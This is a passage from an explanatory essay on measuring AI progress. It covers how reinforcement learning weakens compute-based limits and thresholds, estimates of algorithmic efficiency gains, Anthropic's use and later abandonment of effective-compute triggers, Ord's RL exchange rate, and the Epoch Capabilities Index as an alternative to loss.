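The upper limit on the compute required still holds under RL, but it becomes less useful. If imitating experts would take $10^{33}$ operations and RL reaches the same abilities with fewer, the true requirement is below the limit, and a forecaster who treats the limit as a best guess will expect advanced AI too late. A regulator can't use the limit as a safety margin either, because it is an amount of compute that would be enough for dangerous abilities, and a safety margin has to be too small to produce them. Measuring a finished model's loss doesn't show progress towards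 the limit, since RL can make a model better at solving problems and also easier to tell from a human.

### Reading progress off perplexity

Loss depends on training methods as well as compute, and researchers keep improving those methods. Effective compute adjusts for these improvements. If a new method reaches a given loss with a quarter of the compute the old one needed, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, and a model trained with it has four times as much effective compute as actual compute.

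The best-known estimate of these gains comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). They compared the perplexities of hundreds of language models and inferred how much less compute later models needed for the same result. They estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where that gain came from.

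They removed improvements from a small modern transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from older networks, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for things they couldn't test, such as better data, they accounted for less than a 100-fold gain.

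Most of the remaining gain depends on scale. Before transformers, researchers used LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's, so the advantage grows as models get larger. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute gives a factor of 352 for the switch to transformers. Moving from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance between model size and data adds a further factor of 3.7, and the improvements whose value doesn't depend on scale add a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360. At $10^{16}$ operations, the total might be only about 20.

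The 3,360 figure is also uncertain. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But there is another reason to think 22,000 is too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that more efficient models also tended to be larger, and that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

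Forecasters often assume that better algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by the same amount each year. If the gains depend on scale, developers with small budgets get much less from the same discoveries, and algorithmic progress will slow if compute growth slows. The rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers of the same scale, which means zero annual improvement relative to them.

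Estimates based on perplexity also miss gains from RL. In an earlier example, a model's success rate rose from 20% to 80% while its loss on human solutions rose by just under 0.003 nats per token. If its loss rose that much on a whole corpus, then by Hoffmann's formula a Chinchilla-sized model would appear to have been trained with about 7% less compute. Gundlach and colleagues leave RL out of their accounting for this period, but they cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, though it made answers much more expensive. An estimate like that has to come from benchmark scores.

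### Effective compute in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set out when the company would test its models for dangerous capabilities and strengthen its safeguards. The version that took effect in October 2024 used effective compute in three ways.

Anthropic used effective compute to trigger testing. A model needed a full assessment if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last fully assessed model. By Hoffmann's formula, four times the compute lowers the reducible loss by about 19%, which is less than 0.05 nats at Chinchilla's scale. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of relevant datasets, such as science and code. Using this mix avoids some of the problems with loss on general text.

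If Anthropic had a model that required its stricter security standard but hadn't yet put that standard in place, it would also pause training on any other model that reached the same effective compute.

Lastly, Anthropic defined a dangerous rate of progress. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, the product of 4.2 for more compute, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for improvements after pretraining. AI would count as dramatically accelerating research if two years of such growth happened in one, an increase of about 1,000-fold.

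The 2.8 came from Epoch's work on perplexity, and the 3, for improvements after pretraining, was what Anthropic called an "informal estimate". The threshold is very sensitive to the 3 because the calculation squares it. Two years of normal growth would come to nearly 14,000 if those improvements contributed a factor of 10 a year, and about 140 if they contributed nothing.

Anthropic's definition of effective compute covered improvements in a pretrained model, so gains from fine-tuning and better prompting needed a separate trigger. The company's policy required a new assessment after six months of such gains. Anthropic explained that it used calendar time because it had no metric for them. A model could therefore improve greatly through RL in three months without meeting either trigger, although the official in charge of the policy could still order an assessment.

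Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as in effect since July, no longer uses effective compute and mentions it only in the record of past changes. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and analyzes a new model separately if it judges the model significantly more capable than those already covered. The threshold for accelerated research requires progress in "aggregate capabilities" to reach double its normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. In a footnote's example, a ninefold "effective scaleup" in a normal year would become 81-fold, but the policy doesn't fix a number or name a measure of aggregate capabilities.

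Anthropic says that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but it doesn't attribute the change to RL or to problems with loss. The newly worded threshold can account for gains from any kind of training, but outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed it.

### What is RL compute worth?

A forecaster needs a conversion rate to put RL and pretraining on one scale. Loss can't be used to calculate it, so in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark scores to look for one. He concluded in late 2025 that a model needs about 10,000 times more RL compute to gain as much as it would from 100 times more inference compute, the compute it uses while answering.

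He started with two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME against the logarithm of compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten, or about 10,000 times more RL compute instead of 100 times more inference compute.

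The two accuracies for RL, taken literally, imply a factor of about 4,000. A later graph, on which a 10,000-fold increase took OpenAI's models from 26% to 88%, implies about 7,000. The 10,000 is best read as a round number, and the true factor could easily be several times smaller.

Ord also compared different models. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens, which fits the same exchange rate. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but OpenAI hasn't said how much RL it used, so that comparison is weaker.

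The comparison between inference and pretraining rests on other evidence. Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Jones's board-game experiments and a 2023 study from Epoch both suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more inference, or three factors of ten. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so Ord estimates that a gain the size of one GPT generation would take about a million times more RL.

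Developers could afford the early increases in RL compute because RL started from almost nothing. If a tenfold increase takes RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A graph from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that level of RL compute in July 2025. Ord expected RL to produce one or two more jumps in reasoning before the inexpensive gains ended, and expected most improvement after that to come from longer answers, which cost more to generate.

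Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do. Its main criticism is that the slopes were read off a few points on graphs whose details OpenAI hasn't published. The slope also depends on the RL recipe. In Khatri and colleagues' smaller experiments, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the budget, and OpenAI's methods have probably improved since.

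Epoch also disputes that longer answers will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, though it cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models.

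A more basic difficulty is that for some tasks, no increase in inference is equivalent to RL. Epoch notes that RL lets models do things they couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

Ord connects the shallow slope to RL giving a model far less information per operation than next-token prediction does, but longer attempts explain it better. A constant information disadvantage would shift the whole line to the right without making it less steep. If attempt length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, however, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. Developers might avoid some of this effect by limiting attempt length.

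### Why compute thresholds weaken

Some regulations use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. These rules don't mention loss, but they rely on the same link between compute and capability. In a 2025 article with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI explains why that link has become less reliable. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so total training compute was a reasonable guide to a model's capability.

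Total training compute is less informative when some kinds of training improve a model much more than others for the same compute. Epoch's main example is o1, which it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. Reasoning training probably added less than 10% to the compute, yet with longer reasoning, the score on the science test GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. If a rule applied above $10^{25}$ operations, a model with $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations of pretraining could improve this much and still be exempt.

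This can be true even if Ord is right that RL is very inefficient. Suppose a score rises by 16 points with every tenfold increase in RL compute. Raising RL compute from 0.1% to 1% of pretraining compute adds 16 points and uses less than 1% of total compute. Raising it from 100% to 1,000% adds the same 16 points but takes nine times as much compute as pretraining did. Epoch describes the first kind of increase, and Ord warns about the second. A regulator therefore can't correct the threshold by counting each RL operation as, for example, 20 pretraining operations, because the right weight falls as developers use more RL compute.

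Rules based on training compute may leave out some of the compute used to develop a model. When a student model is distilled from a teacher, many rules count only the student's own training. Epoch cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Rules are also inconsistent about compute used by models that generate training text or judge answers during RL. For example, the EU's act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, while a US executive order, since revoked, did not. After training, access to tools can improve a model further without any more training compute.

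Epoch still considers compute thresholds useful. Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and the most capable models will probably still be among the most expensive. A threshold can therefore help regulators choose which models to examine, as long as they don't assume that models below it are safe.

### Gaps that close in loss and stay open elsewhere

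The table quantifies Fogelson and colleagues' comparison of a rich developer, whose budget keeps growing, with one whose budget is fixed. Both developers start with a reducible loss of 0.24 nats, and loss follows Hoffmann's formula. Each year, better hardware and algorithms multiply both developers' effective compute by 4, and the rich developer also quadruples its spending. A task is a chain of steps, each as reliable as one token, and task length is the number of steps a model completes half the time.

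| Years | Loss, fixed budget | Loss, growing budget | Gap in loss | Task length, fixed budget | Task length, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 8 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.0034 | 0.025 | 24 | 204 |
| 20 | 0.0034 | 0.00005 | 0.0034 | 204 | 14,400 |

After 20 years, the gap in loss between the two models has almost disappeared, but the rich developer's model can complete tasks 70 times as long as the other model can.

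Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between developers always closes in the long run if a measure has an upper limit, as accuracy does. If the measure has no upper limit and grows fairly regularly, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than $\ln\ln C$, where $C$ is effective compute. A measure equal to $\ln\ln C$ would rise by only about 0.7 as compute grew from $10^{10}$ to $10^{20}$, yet the rich developer would keep a constant lead on it. The developer who spends more therefore keeps a lead on almost any useful measure without an upper limit.

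Convergence "in the long run" can take decades. On a benchmark of 100-step problems, the developers in the example would be 65 percentage points apart after ten years and still 28 points apart after twenty. A regulator concerned with the next decade could see the gap on such a benchmark widen, even though in theory it eventually closes.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the effect of restricting chip exports depends on the risk. Restrictions can keep a rival behind indefinitely on a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks an AI can complete. But they only delay a rival from reaching a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon. Chess already shows both patterns, since the strongest programs may keep improving with more compute, while a cheap phone can beat any human champion.

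Someone has to decide whether the harm from a particular danger depends on a model's error rate, on the number of targets it can attack, or on whether it can do something at all, because the mathematics doesn't determine which measure is right. Loss doesn't help with that decision because its units don't correspond to any of the three. The proofs also assume that everyone benefits from better algorithms, and gaps would close more slowly if leading developers kept their discoveries secret.

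### A scale built from benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is the main attempt to replace loss with a single measure of finished models. Epoch AI notes that models usually reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, so individual benchmarks are a poor basis for long-term trends. The index combines many benchmarks into a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model.

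For a model with capability $c$ on a test with difficulty $d$, the expected score has the form

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(c - d)}}$$

where $a$ sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose $a$ is 1 for two tests. Model A scores 27% on the easier test and model B scores 88%, which puts B three units above A. On the harder test, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore five units above A, even though they have no test in common. Epoch AI does this with 41 benchmarks, then rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

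The method uses no data on dates or compute, but its capability estimates for leading models rise roughly in a straight line over time. Fogelson and colleagues add that these estimates correlate strongly with the logarithm of training compute. This makes the index a natural candidate for judging whether progress has accelerated, which Anthropic's 2026 policy requires, and the paper lists detecting rapid acceleration as one of the index's uses.

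In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record index score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. That is 24 points higher than GPT-5, which came out shortly before Ord predicted an end to gains from RL that took little compute. The increase doesn't refute his exchange rate, because the index can't separate the effect of RL from the effects of better data, more pretraining or longer answers. But a forecaster who took his argument to mean that overall progress would slow would have been wrong so far.

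The index has a great advantage over loss because it includes what RL adds, but it lacks several of loss's useful properties. Developers can measure loss continuously during training and predict it from small models, but they can compute an index score only for a model good enough to take the tests. A model's loss on a fixed text also stays the same, whereas its index score depends on the other models and tests in the calculation. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put it at 166 in October. New results or changes to the method can move a score by a couple of points even if the model stays the same. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes one such change, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

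A model that leads by two points overall can also trail in a particular field. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Average loss hides differences between subjects too, though a developer can always measure loss separately on code and mathematics.

An index value is also harder to interpret than a loss value. Epoch AI calls it "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. The index has no natural zero or maximum, whereas loss has a floor, though its exact value is uncertain. The index can rank models reliably only if some tests are still hard for them, so Epoch has to keep adding harder ones. Developers can also train their models on problems that resemble the tests, which would raise their index scores more than their ability elsewhere.

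Replacing loss with the index would also change the forecast of the gap between rich and poor developers. If the index keeps rising with the logarithm of compute, a developer whose effective compute grows faster will pull further ahead on the index every year, while the gap in loss between its models and poorer developers' models shrinks towards zero.
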